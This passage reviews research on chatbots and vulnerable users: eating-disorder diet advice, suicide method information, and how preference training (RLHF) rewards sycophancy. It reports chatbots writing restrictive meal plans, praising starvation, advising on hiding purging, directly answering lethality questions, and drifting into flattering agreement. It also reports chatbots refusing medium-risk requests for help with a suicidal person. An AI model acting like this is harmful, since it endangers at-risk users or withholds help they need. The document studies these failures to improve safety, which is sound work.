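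The best-known early failure involved Tessa, a chatbot that specialists designed for people at risk of eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it for more than a year and received positive feedback at first. Tessa was originally rule-based, choosing from a limited set of prewritten replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped create it, said in an NPR broadcast carried by UALR Public Radio (2023) that "by design, it couldn't go off the rails" and that her team kept it narrow because AI was not ready for these users.

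In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. This let Tessa compose replies that no specialist had reviewed. Tessa recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA dismissed an advocate's complaint about these replies, then deleted its statement when evidence supported the complaint. NEDA shut Tessa down in 2023.

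Cass and NEDA disagreed about who was responsible. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told NPR that the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it (NPR report published by WYSU, 2023). She had also said that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" (TheWrap, *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*). Both organisations apologised.

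Tessa gave advice that any diet website might publish, but it was dangerous because of who was reading it. Prewritten replies can be dangerous for the same reason. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Winecoff and Klyman about a rule-based chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they typed. Some users named a visible sign of starvation, and the chatbot praised that too. Her team found the problem by reading real conversations and changed the design, which was possible because there were few replies to check.

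Also in 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, tested popular general-purpose AI tools. CCDH's *AI and Eating Disorders* reports that the tools generated harmful content about eating disorders 41% of the time. The tools included image generators, and the researchers were trying to obtain harmful content, so the figure is not a rate for chatbots alone or for ordinary use. In August 2025 CCDH published a test of ChatGPT, whose default model was then GPT-4o. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They classed 53% of 1,200 replies across all three subjects as harmful. CCDH later repeated the test with a newer model.

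Companion sites let users create characters for other people to talk to. Winecoff and Klyman cite reports of characters that encouraged disordered eating, including some that acted as an eating disorder "coach". A general-purpose chatbot that writes a restrictive plan for someone with anorexia has usually failed to detect that the user is vulnerable, whereas a pro-anorexia character is following its creator's instructions. Better detection of vulnerable users would not fix such a character, so the site has to find and remove it.

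### Separating the user from the request

CCDH's percentages cannot show whether a model was reacting to the person or to the request. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Each of its 11,712 prompts combined a context, meaning what the user disclosed or implied, with a request, and the researchers labelled each part neutral or risky. A neutral context might express a wish to eat well or lose weight, while a risky one disclosed an eating disorder or misrepresented who was asking. A neutral request might be for ideas about what to eat that day, and a risky one for a severely restrictive meal plan.

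The researchers sent each prompt as a single message to three small models that anyone can download: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A program sorted the replies by whether the model refused. An eating disorder clinician who co-wrote the paper rated a sample of 268 replies as safe or unsafe. The table shows full refusals across all prompts and the share of unsafe replies in the clinician's sample, which had 21 to 23 replies for each model and condition. The paper appeared in June 2026.

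| Context and request | Qwen 2.5 refused | Gemma 2 refused | Llama 3.1 refused | Qwen 2.5 unsafe | Gemma 2 unsafe | Llama 3.1 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Only the request risky | 0% | 2% | 16% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Only the context risky | 46% | 94% | 46% | 91% | 0% | 43% |
| Both risky | 70% | 83% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 39% |

The paper's introduction describes unsafe replies rising from about 30% for neutral requests to 68.2% in risky contexts, but the two figures come from different models. The 30% is for Gemma and Llama, while the 68.2% is 15 of Qwen's 22 replies when both halves were risky. Gemma's share of unsafe replies fell to zero in risky contexts. Across all three models, 22% of replies were unsafe when both halves were neutral and 36% when both were risky. The highest share, 71%, came when a user disclosed nothing and made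 a risky request. All three models rarely refused in that condition, which resembles the situation of a person with anorexia who hides it.

The clinician's sample is a poor guide to how often each model would fail. Qwen refused 70% of the prompts in which both halves were risky but none of those in the sample, so 68.2% probably overstates its failure rate. The full set of prompts also differs from real traffic. More than four-fifths ask whether the user may eat a particular item, and some of the risky prompts are about non-food items, which the models handled better than risky diet requests.

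The clinician's comments explain some of the failures. In one recurring failure, the model advised the user to consult a doctor or dietitian and then wrote the meal plan anyway. The reply sounded careful, but the plan was just as usable as it would have been without the warning. A less obvious problem arose when the user asked questions such as whether they may eat butter. People with eating disorders may seek this kind of permission repeatedly, and a direct answer that discusses fat content and portion size can reinforce the habit.

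Refusals also depended on which disorder the prompt named. Llama fully refused 82% of prompts that named anorexia nervosa and 41% of those that named binge-eating disorder. When a prompt misrepresented who was asking, Qwen became much more compliant, while Gemma continued to refuse.

"Food noise" in the paper's title means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. The researchers counted words that might encourage such thoughts, including terms for restriction, quantities and fashionable healthy foods, and found them in nearly all replies that gave advice. But the list includes everyday words such as "fresh" and "carrots", so almost any meal suggestion would match it. A more informative finding is that the clinician objected to the tone of some harmless-looking answers, which divided foods into healthy and less healthy ones and kept recommending the same few "clean" dishes.

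### Real questions and invented profiles

Prompts written by researchers state the risk more clearly than most people would. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) instead used 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum, where the writers' slang and goals often hinted at illness. It tested three newer downloadable models: Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.6 27B. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who co-created Tessa, co-wrote the paper.

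Each model received every question 17 times, once alone and 16 times with an invented user profile. The profiles imitated those of pro-anorexia accounts on X and differed in the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). About 70% also signalled an eating disorder, for instance by mentioning a relapse. This let the researchers compare replies to the same question from users who differed in a single respect.

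A Claude model rated each reply as low, medium or high risk in each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories. A score of 100% meant low risk in every category. With profiles, GLM-5.2 averaged 82.8%, Gemma 4 averaged 79.5% and Qwen 3.6 averaged 67.7%. Without profiles, the averages were six to eight points lower and high-risk ratings were about twice as common. The models were best at avoiding advice on concealment. With the question alone, they did worst on generalised advice and the encouragement of disordered behaviours, the two categories closest to calorie restriction.

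Scores were 10 to 14 points higher when the profile disclosed an eating disorder than when the models were given the question alone. The models evidently had some ability to respond more safely but often failed to use it when the signs were only implicit. The same profiles also gave details such as body size, so the disclosure may not account for the whole difference. Replies to these profiles were more cautious about diets but worse at correcting narrow ideas about who can have an eating disorder.

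#### Less protection for larger users

Users' body size made the largest difference to the scores. Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2 scored about 15 points higher when replying to users with a low BMI than to matched users with a high BMI, and Qwen 3.6 scored about 25 points higher. The models also gave safer replies to women than to men and to white users than to Black or Asian users, but those gaps were generally below five points.

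Some extra caution towards underweight users is reasonable, because losing more weight puts them in immediate physical danger. But people with atypical anorexia can be severely ill without being underweight, and others are likely to tell them that losing weight would be good for them. Sharon Maxwell, an advocate whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said such advice had allowed her to "go undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years and then almost die". A chatbot that relaxes its standards for larger users can give them the same harmful advice.

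#### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, a clinician rated 90 replies to 30 of the questions, and the two agreed on 74% of them. The judge rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the models' real scores may be worse than the published ones. The judge underrated the risk most often for concealment, in a quarter of cases.

Only one clinician took part in this check, and that clinician saw the replies without the original questions, so some disagreements may reflect missing information. All 90 replies came from the tests without profiles, so nobody has compared the judge with a clinician on the replies that produced the disclosure and body-size results. The judge had access to each profile, and any bias in how it scored replies to thin or large users could have widened or narrowed the differences in those results.

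Every test consisted of one message and one reply, with a limit of 150 words. Wang and colleagues warn that safety may get worse as a conversation continues, in which case their scores overstate how safe the models are in real use. Because every question came from an eating disorder forum, the study did not test whether the models would be needlessly cautious with ordinary dieters.

### mPACT-ED

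mpathic, a Seattle company founded by clinicians, developed mPACT-ED, the eating disorder part of a set of tests published on 12 May 2026. The main strengths of mPACT-ED are its longer conversations and human scoring. Licensed clinicians wrote the multi-turn scenarios, which range from early symptoms to severe illness, and trained clinicians scored the replies for both helpful and harmful behaviour. Many cues were indirect. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the simulated users might present disordered eating as dieting, discipline, fitness or a way to improve their health.

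All the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall result and the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed better in high-risk scenarios than in subtle ones. GPT-5.2 did well on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information, so a single average score would have hidden its main weakness.

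GeekWire describes a conversation in which a user casually mentioned misusing a medicine, a clear sign of disordered eating. The model's reply called this a "smart mom move" and included a question about the brand. In another conversation, a model gave detailed instructions for concealing purging. GeekWire does not name the models or report how often such failures occurred.

mpathic has a commercial interest in the results. It earns money by advising leading AI developers on how their models handle such conversations, and its *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) discloses that its clients may include companies whose models it tested. The company says it applies the same standards to everyone. Several outside specialists, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, endorsed the method in that announcement. The finding that models are weak on eating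 disorders is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested different models and used a different kind of scoring. No similar results support the ranking of individual models, and developers have since released newer models.

### The dispute over refusal

One remedy would be to make chatbots refuse risky requests for diet advice, and Pucci and colleagues provide some evidence for it. Their clinician rated all 60 full refusals in the sample as safe, compared with 44.7% of the 208 replies that gave advice. They conclude that models should refuse as the risk in a prompt increases.

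Wang and colleagues argue that refusal works poorly for this subject. People often ask about food, exercise and appearance, and a chatbot that refused such questions indiscriminately would treat normal concerns as illness and withhold useful guidance. Refusal also depends on the model detecting the danger, so it does little for users who hide an eating disorder. It might also lead more users to hide one, since someone who discloses anorexia and gets a flat refusal has a reason not to mention it next time.

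Blunt restrictions on social media have sometimes backfired. Winecoff and Klyman report that when Instagram restricted searches for certain pro-eating-disorder hashtags, users changed the spellings, and those who adopted the new spellings engaged more with the material. Aggressive moderation elsewhere removed posts that people had written to support their recovery, and some of them felt they had lost a community. A chatbot's refusal does not delete anyone's posts, but the user can still go to a pro-anorexia forum or a more compliant chatbot.

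The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted were also wary of relying on refusal. They doubted that sending a user to a health service's fact sheet would be enough, especially if the user was isolated and looking for validation. They suggested a chatbot might pause, ask a reflective question and encourage the person to seek help.

One argument for refusal is that continuing the conversation gives a model more opportunities to do harm, as in the replies that opened with a warning and then supplied a meal plan. Winecoff and Klyman add that people with eating disorders may not interpret a caveat as developers intend. They also cite a ten-day study of a chatbot for managing eating disorders. Participants valued having somewhere to talk without judgement and trusted the chatbot highly, but it sometimes supported dieting or drew attention to weight. A short refusal may be safer if a model cannot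 reliably keep harmful details out of a longer answer.

Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of refusal. Wang and colleagues count only a flat, untailored rejection, and they found a refusal rate of 0.04%. They can give their best rating to a reply that declines to write a plan, responds to the person's distress and offers support. Pucci and colleagues class some such replies as full refusals, including those that direct the user to a doctor or support organisation. The low rate in Wang and colleagues' newer study therefore does not mean that the models agreed to nearly everything. For a user who has disclosed anorexia, both groups could accept a safe completion without a diet plan.

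They would have more trouble agreeing on users who reveal little. Withholding numerical targets from everyone would protect some people with hidden eating disorders but give many others less specific help. Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), in *From Skepticism to Support*, argue that specialised tools built by experts can help people at risk, whereas general-purpose AI often produces harmful content. But people who don't think they are ill have little reason to choose a specialised tool over the chatbot they already use. None of the tests followed real users to answer the central clinical question, which is what kind of reply leads them to eat more, eat less or seek treatment.

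## Responses that give suicide method information

Method information is detail that would help a person choose a suicide method, prepare for it or carry it out. It includes how likely a method is to kill, what it requires, where to get the means and how to avoid interruption.

General facts about suicide fall outside this definition. A chatbot can give suicide rates by region, explain the warning signs or correct the myth that asking people about suicide puts the idea in their heads. Naming a method does not meet the definition by itself, since official statistics also name methods. A response meets it only if the detail makes an attempt easier or more likely to be fatal.

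Prevention advice may mention the same objects as method information, but its purpose is to keep a person away from the means of suicide, for example by telling a family what to lock away. The scoring guide for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, makes the same distinction. According to Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the guide rates sharing methods as potentially very harmful, and gives the same rating to a chatbot that fails to advise a user in immediate danger to get away from the means.

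Encouraging suicide is a separate failure from giving method information. A chatbot encourages suicide when it presents death as a good or inevitable choice, which it can do without describing any method. It can also describe a method in detail while urging the user not to use it.

### Who might be asking

A question about which means of suicide are most dangerous could come from any of the people in this table.

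| Person | What would help | What the reply can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | How to ask a patient about access to means and agree on limits | Toxicity data, which professional references supply |
| Researcher | Published death rates, datasets, help with study design | Practical steps and sources of supply |
| Novelist | The character's state of mind, the effect on those left behind | An accurate procedure |
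| Worried parent | What to lock up or remove, warning signs, how to raise the subject | How much of anything is dangerous |
| Person in crisis | A direct question about their safety, distance from the means, a crisis line, someone to be with | All method information, including comparisons |

A chatbot can give the useful part of each answer with little or no method detail, so this limit is easier to keep than the one for diet advice. A chatbot cannot check who is asking, but a suicidal person who pretends to be a parent learns mainly what to put out of reach. That answer still reveals some method information, because the items to lock up are also possible means of suicide. Withholding toxicity data also delays doctors who need it urgently.

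Requests from novelists may be the hardest to handle, because a person writing about suicide can also be suicidal. Transluce found in August 2026 that newer models had become much better at responding to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Axios reported from the same test that most models also helped too readily with farewell notes when the user was visibly distressed. A farewell note need not contain method information, but a distressed user's request for one is a warning sign, and the chatbot should treat that user as a person in crisis.

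Chatbots have long been fairly good at answering people who are worried about a suicidal friend. For *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (2025), Campbell, Babb and colleagues told chatbots about a suicidal friend with a previous attempt, then asked about warning signs and where to find help. They chose this story partly because teenagers sometimes describe their own suicidal thoughts as a friend's. Two trained school counsellors assessed the replies. In March 2023, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat all gave a crisis line, but only Bing gave the 988 number and suggested further resources. None addressed how lethal the friend's situation might be.

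By summer 2024, replies from ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 2, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot were generally more detailed and put more emphasis on the 988 crisis line. Campbell and colleagues also used software to score the replies' tone and apparent authenticity, but those scores don't measure safety. The study did not include requests for suicide methods, so it shows only that chatbots could help a concerned friend without giving method information.

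### The argument for withholding method information

The argument for withholding suicide method information depends on three claims: access to means affects whether people die, knowledge is part of access, and a chatbot gives a suicidal person something a web search would not. If all three are true, withholding the information should prevent some deaths, but refusals could also do enough harm to cancel that benefit.

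#### Access to means

Between 1963 and 1975, annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) attributed the fall to a change, made for reasons unrelated to suicide, that gradually removed one common method from people's homes. That method accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963 and had almost disappeared by 1975.

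Total suicides in England and Wales would not have fallen if everybody who could not use one method had used another. The idea that people will switch methods, called substitution, is the standard objection. Lubin and colleagues (2010) found a similar result after the Israeli army stopped soldiers from taking one means of suicide home at weekends. Suicides among soldiers fell by 40%, mostly because there were fewer at weekends, and weekday suicides did not change significantly.

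When access to one site or method is restricted, some people do use another. After a Canadian city blocked access to one site, deaths there stopped, but deaths by the same method across the city did not fall in the first few years (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010). A longer follow-up found that citywide deaths by that method did fall, without a matching rise in deaths by other methods (Sinyor and colleagues, 2017).

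Restricting access to the means of suicide probably works because many suicidal crises are short. In *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had started to act within ten minutes of first thinking of it. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped during an attempt, and about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. People who survive or can be stopped may be less determined than those who die, which weakens both studies. But together with the population studies, they make this the best-supported part of the argument.

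#### Knowledge as part of access

Those policies restricted physical access, whereas a chatbot supplies only information. The evidence on the effects of information alone is more mixed. Marzuk and colleagues (1993) studied suicides in New York City after the publication of a book that explained suicide methods. Deaths by one method it recommended rose from 8 to 33 in a year, but the total number of suicides did not increase. Readers seem to have switched methods, and the book may not have led to additional deaths.

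In Hong Kong and Taiwan, news reports spread a suicide method that had been almost unknown there. Liu and colleagues (2007) found that deaths by the new method rose without an equivalent fall in deaths by other methods, which increased the overall suicide rate. Method information therefore seems most dangerous when it introduces people to a method they didn't know about.

Almost every adult already knows several suicide methods, but people who attempt suicide often misjudge how dangerous a method is, and some survive as a result. Accurate comparisons could correct these misjudgments even if they mention no method that is new to the person. The case for withholding comparisons and practical details is therefore stronger than the case for avoiding any mention of methods.

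#### What a chatbot adds to a web search

The most common objection to refusing is that anyone can already find the information in a library or through a search engine, so a refusal protects nobody.

A chatbot can make information about suicide methods easier to use. It can combine scattered material into one answer, so the reader does not have to judge which sources are reliable. It can tailor the answer to the person's circumstances, including what they have at home. It can also answer follow-up questions, resolving doubts that might have made an ambivalent person stop. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT provided this kind of help.

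A chatbot may also suggest the next step itself. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts about self-harm and suicide and counted how many replies included a follow-up suggestion. GPT-5.2 made one in 90% of its replies, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5 in 20%. These suggestions could be harmless or even helpful, but a static web page doesn't make them.

The claim that chatbots are more dangerous than search engines rests more on reasoning than on evidence. No study appears to have compared suicidal people who asked a chatbot with similar people who used a search engine. The difference may also be shrinking, since search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their results. That weakens the case for treating chatbots as uniquely dangerous, but it could equally be a reason to apply the same limits to search engines. A refusal can be useful even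 if the information is available elsewhere, because a delay may be enough if the crisis is short.

#### Whether refusal drives people away

The strongest objection to refusing is that a suicidal person may feel rejected if the chatbot's replies turn cold when they disclose their thoughts. They may have chosen a chatbot because they feared being judged by other people. If they feel rejected, they may stop talking about suicide or move to a forum where others will answer.

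The best evidence for this concern comes from *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, a paper by Judd, Vaz and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In July 2025, they tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. They wrote statements that each revealed one of seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, and arranged them in random order for five fictional clients. Then 43 therapists and trainees put the statements into their own words, sent them to the model one at a time and assessed its 829 replies.

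Only 14% of the replies invited the user to keep talking about the problem, and invitations became rarer as the user revealed more. Judd and colleagues estimate that when a user disclosed past self-injury, the model was only 16% as likely to offer an invitation after seven messages as after the first. Over the same span it became more likely to acknowledge the risk, so a failure to detect the risk doesn't fully explain the decline. Nearly every reply expressed empathy and told the user to seek support, but only 41% named a specific service.

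Good clinical practice is to talk about suicide directly. Judd and colleagues cite a review which found that asking about suicide does not create suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Other chatbots may share the problem with OLMo-2-32b, which is not a leading commercial model. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports that when six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were given very high-risk disclosures, few of their replies invited further discussion. A sympathetic reply may also fail to connect the user with help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently do not refer people to resources.

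These findings don't show that chatbots should supply methods. Judd and colleagues did not test requests for them, and the therapists were role-playing, so the study cannot show whether a suicidal person would feel abandoned or go elsewhere. It does show that a chatbot can withdraw from someone who has asked for nothing dangerous. The objection is therefore persuasive against ending the conversation, but much weaker against a safe completion that continues it. Some users will still leave, and nobody has measured how many.

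### The RAND-led test

Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, and his colleagues tested whether chatbots' willingness to answer questions about suicide matched clinicians' view of the risk. They wrote 30 questions, which clinicians sorted into five levels from very low to very high risk, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). The team asked each of three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) every question 100 times, producing 9,000 replies. The journal *Psychiatric Services* published the study on 26 August 2025.

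The researchers recorded whether each reply answered directly. A direct answer can be appropriate. For example, a student asking about regional suicide rates should get one rather than a needless refusal.

All three chatbots declined the very high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude answered the very low-risk ones every time. Responses to questions between those extremes were much less consistent. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest risk category 78% of the time. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about the lethality of methods. Yet Euronews (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes declined medium-risk questions, which included requests for advice on helping someone with suicidal thoughts.

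The chatbots therefore answered some questions that could help a person die by suicide and declined others that could help prevent it. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that they responded to how alarming a question sounded rather than to what the answer would enable. A factual question about lethality can sound academic, while a plea for help contains the words that models are trained to avoid for safety.

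The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found the same weakness at intermediate risk across four studies, including the RAND-led test. In another of these studies, which used cases of military veterans, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however urgent the case. The veterans study tested how well chatbots judged a person's risk, whereas the RAND-led test measured whether they answered questions.

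The 30 questions were single messages with no earlier conversation. In practice, a user may ask about lethality after an hour of expressing despair, or after saying that they are a pharmacist. The clinicians graded each question alone, so the test cannot show whether a chatbot would take such context into account.

### Newer models

Stamatis and colleagues asked three later OpenAI models the same 30 questions through the API and published the results in January 2026. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

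| Risk level | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium (10 questions) | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| High (5 questions) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Very high (6 questions) | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The newer models still nearly always declined the most dangerous questions. GPT-5.1's 13.7% came from a single question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. GPT-5 answered high-risk questions far less often than ChatGPT-4o mini, but GPT-5.1 answered them about as often as the older model. There are only five questions at that level, so a change in the responses to one of them can move the average by as much as 20 points. Even so, we can't assume from these results that each new version will be safer than the last.

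The same researchers ran two tests of clearly unsafe requests, including attempts over several messages to talk the model into providing methods. All three models responded appropriately almost every time. They did worse on self-harm and suicide prompts from the CCDH test of ChatGPT, where GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.2 29% and GPT-5.1 44%. The difference suggests that a high score for refusing blatant requests is a poor guide to how a model handles less obvious ones, including those in which the user gives a false purpose.

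Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. They tested Ash alongside the OpenAI models. It gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of the self-harm and suicide prompts and never directly answered a high-risk question, but it directly answered only about 5% of the very low-risk questions. The paper presents Ash as better calibrated to risk, although a chatbot can also have a low rate of harmful replies because it rarely answers any question directly. Since Ash is built for therapy, some of its replies that weren't direct answers may have been reasonable questions back to the user.

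Tests from other organisations support the finding that explicit danger is now easier for chatbots to handle. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, in mpathic's suicide benchmark, published in May 2026. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, Axios reported, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for safety and helpfulness.

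Rosebud, which makes a journaling app, tested some of the newest models in a 2026 update to *Introducing CARE*. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies each, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed critically in 4% of replies and GPT-6 Astra in 18%. The test has only five single-message scenarios. It scores whether a model recognizes a crisis and how well it helps, as well as whether it prevents harm, so GPT-6 Astra's result is a warning sign but does not show how often the model gives method information.

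### VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests whole conversations with suicidal users. Spring Health, which provides mental health care through employers and health plans, led its development. Anyone can download and run the May 2026 version, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*. A full test of one model costs about $220.

A language model plays 100 fictional users. Clinicians set the suicide risk to high for 30 of them, medium for 30, low for 30 and none for 10, who serve as a control group. The users also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they share their thoughts. Each user has two separate conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

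An LLM judge then scores the conversations on five dimensions:

- whether the chatbot detects possible risk;
- whether it asks clear questions to confirm the risk;
- whether it guides the user to human care;
- whether it is supportive without reinforcing suicidal thinking;
- whether it respects the limits of an AI, which includes withholding methods.

For each dimension, the judge answers a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with those about the most serious failures. The first failure it finds determines the rating, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", and the judge moves on to the next dimension. If it finds none, the chatbot has followed best practice. Using narrow questions made ratings more consistent and lets developers see what went wrong.

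Finally, for each dimension, the program calculates the share of conversations with each rating, leaving out conversations where the dimension did not apply.

#### Agreement with clinicians

Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version with ten fictional users. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with three independently rating each conversation. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between a GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

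This agreement is much better than SIM-VAIL's, probably in part because the clinicians trained together and followed a detailed form. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The four LLM judges tested identified between 77% and 85% of the responses that clinicians rated as highly harmful.

The simulated users were less convincing than the scoring. Clinicians found their general presentation mostly realistic but their writing style only somewhat realistic. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched their instructions in just over a third of ratings. The test may therefore not reliably include enough users who disclose little, who are the hardest to protect.

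#### Results

In May 2026, Belli and colleagues reported results for four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4. They give 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score, which preserves detail but makes the models hard to rank. Hawrilenko writes in *We Need AI Chatbots to Identify Suicide Risk Every Single Time* that, in earlier results, many models did well on some dimensions and struggled on others.

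Even a complete profile would not show how often a model gave suicide method information. This failure falls under the same dimension as diagnosing the user, glamorising suicide and encouraging reliance on AI, and the judge records only the first failure it finds.

The clinicians' ratings in the earlier study are more informative. In 10 of their 270 ratings on that dimension (3.7%), the clinicians recorded that the chatbot had shared information about possible methods. Each conversation received three ratings, so those ten came from at least four of the 90 conversations. The GPT-4o judge flagged only two. Chatbots much more often failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or currently safe, even though they almost always noticed that something was wrong. This failure accounted for 53% of ratings on the dimension for confirming risk.

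The low rate for method information is encouraging but hard to interpret. The fictional users' main defining traits do not include asking about methods, so some chatbots may have given no method information only because nobody asked. The test also uses the API, as SIM-VAIL does, rather than the companies' own apps.

Spring Health also has a commercial interest in the test. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew reports that the company's own AI scored 82 out of 100, above general-purpose chatbots, after the company used an initial score of 76 to improve it. The product has the narrow job of preparing clients for a first therapy session and can hand them over to a clinician at any hour. Developers can also tune a model to the test's fictional users, because these are public. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checks the scores companies report.

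## Why chatbots learn to agree, and why long conversations make it worse

In many of the harmful replies described so far, the user proposes something and the chatbot goes along with it. This is partly due to sycophancy, which developers can create by accident when they train a model to give the replies people prefer. Long conversations make the problem worse because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones.

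### How preference training rewards agreement

Chatbots can become sycophantic during a stage of post-training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then tune the chatbot to score well with it, adding a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

To turn people's choices between two replies into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is:

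P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two replies' scores matters. If the scores are equal, a person is equally likely to choose either reply. If one reply scores a point higher, there is a 73% chance that a person will choose it. The formula has no separate term for truth or safety. If people tend to choose flattering replies, the reward model learns to score flattery highly.

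Developers often combine several scores, and the result depends on how each is weighted. The invented scores below are for two replies to the sleepless user who wants to resign tomorrow. The agreeable reply praises the plan and drafts the letter. The safer reply acknowledges the excitement but suggests sleeping and talking to a friend first. The developer adds a user-approval score at half weight.

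| Score | Agreeable reply | Safer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 1 | 2 |
| User-approval score | 3 | 0 |
| Main score plus half the approval score | 2.5 | 2 |

The safer reply scores higher on the main measure, but the agreeable reply scores higher once user approval is counted too. Training can therefore teach a chatbot to draft the letter without anyone deciding that drafting it is a good idea.

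Tuning can then turn a small difference in score into a strong tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which the tuned model gives each reply in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. If the original model gave the two replies equally often, then with β at 1 the tuned model would give the agreeable reply 27% of the time using the main score alone and 62% of the time using the combined score. With β at 4, the figures would be 2% and 88%. Harder tuning therefore makes the model safer only if the scores favour the safer reply, and otherwise makes it more sycophantic.

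Shapira and colleagues also checked how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score. With more candidates, the chosen reply agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others.

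These questions had known answers, but a person comparing two replies to a manic user's business plan has none to check against and may rely more on which reply sounds kinder.

#### Why people choose agreeable replies

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, and evidence that human preferences contribute to it. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views. Sometimes both people and reward models preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

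Shapira and colleagues suggest that a person comparing replies may choose the more supportive one without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that, if the second explanation matters, sycophancy should be worst when the user who wrote the message also rates the reply. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings this way. A manic user who rates a reply about their own plan does so with the same impaired judgement that produced the plan.

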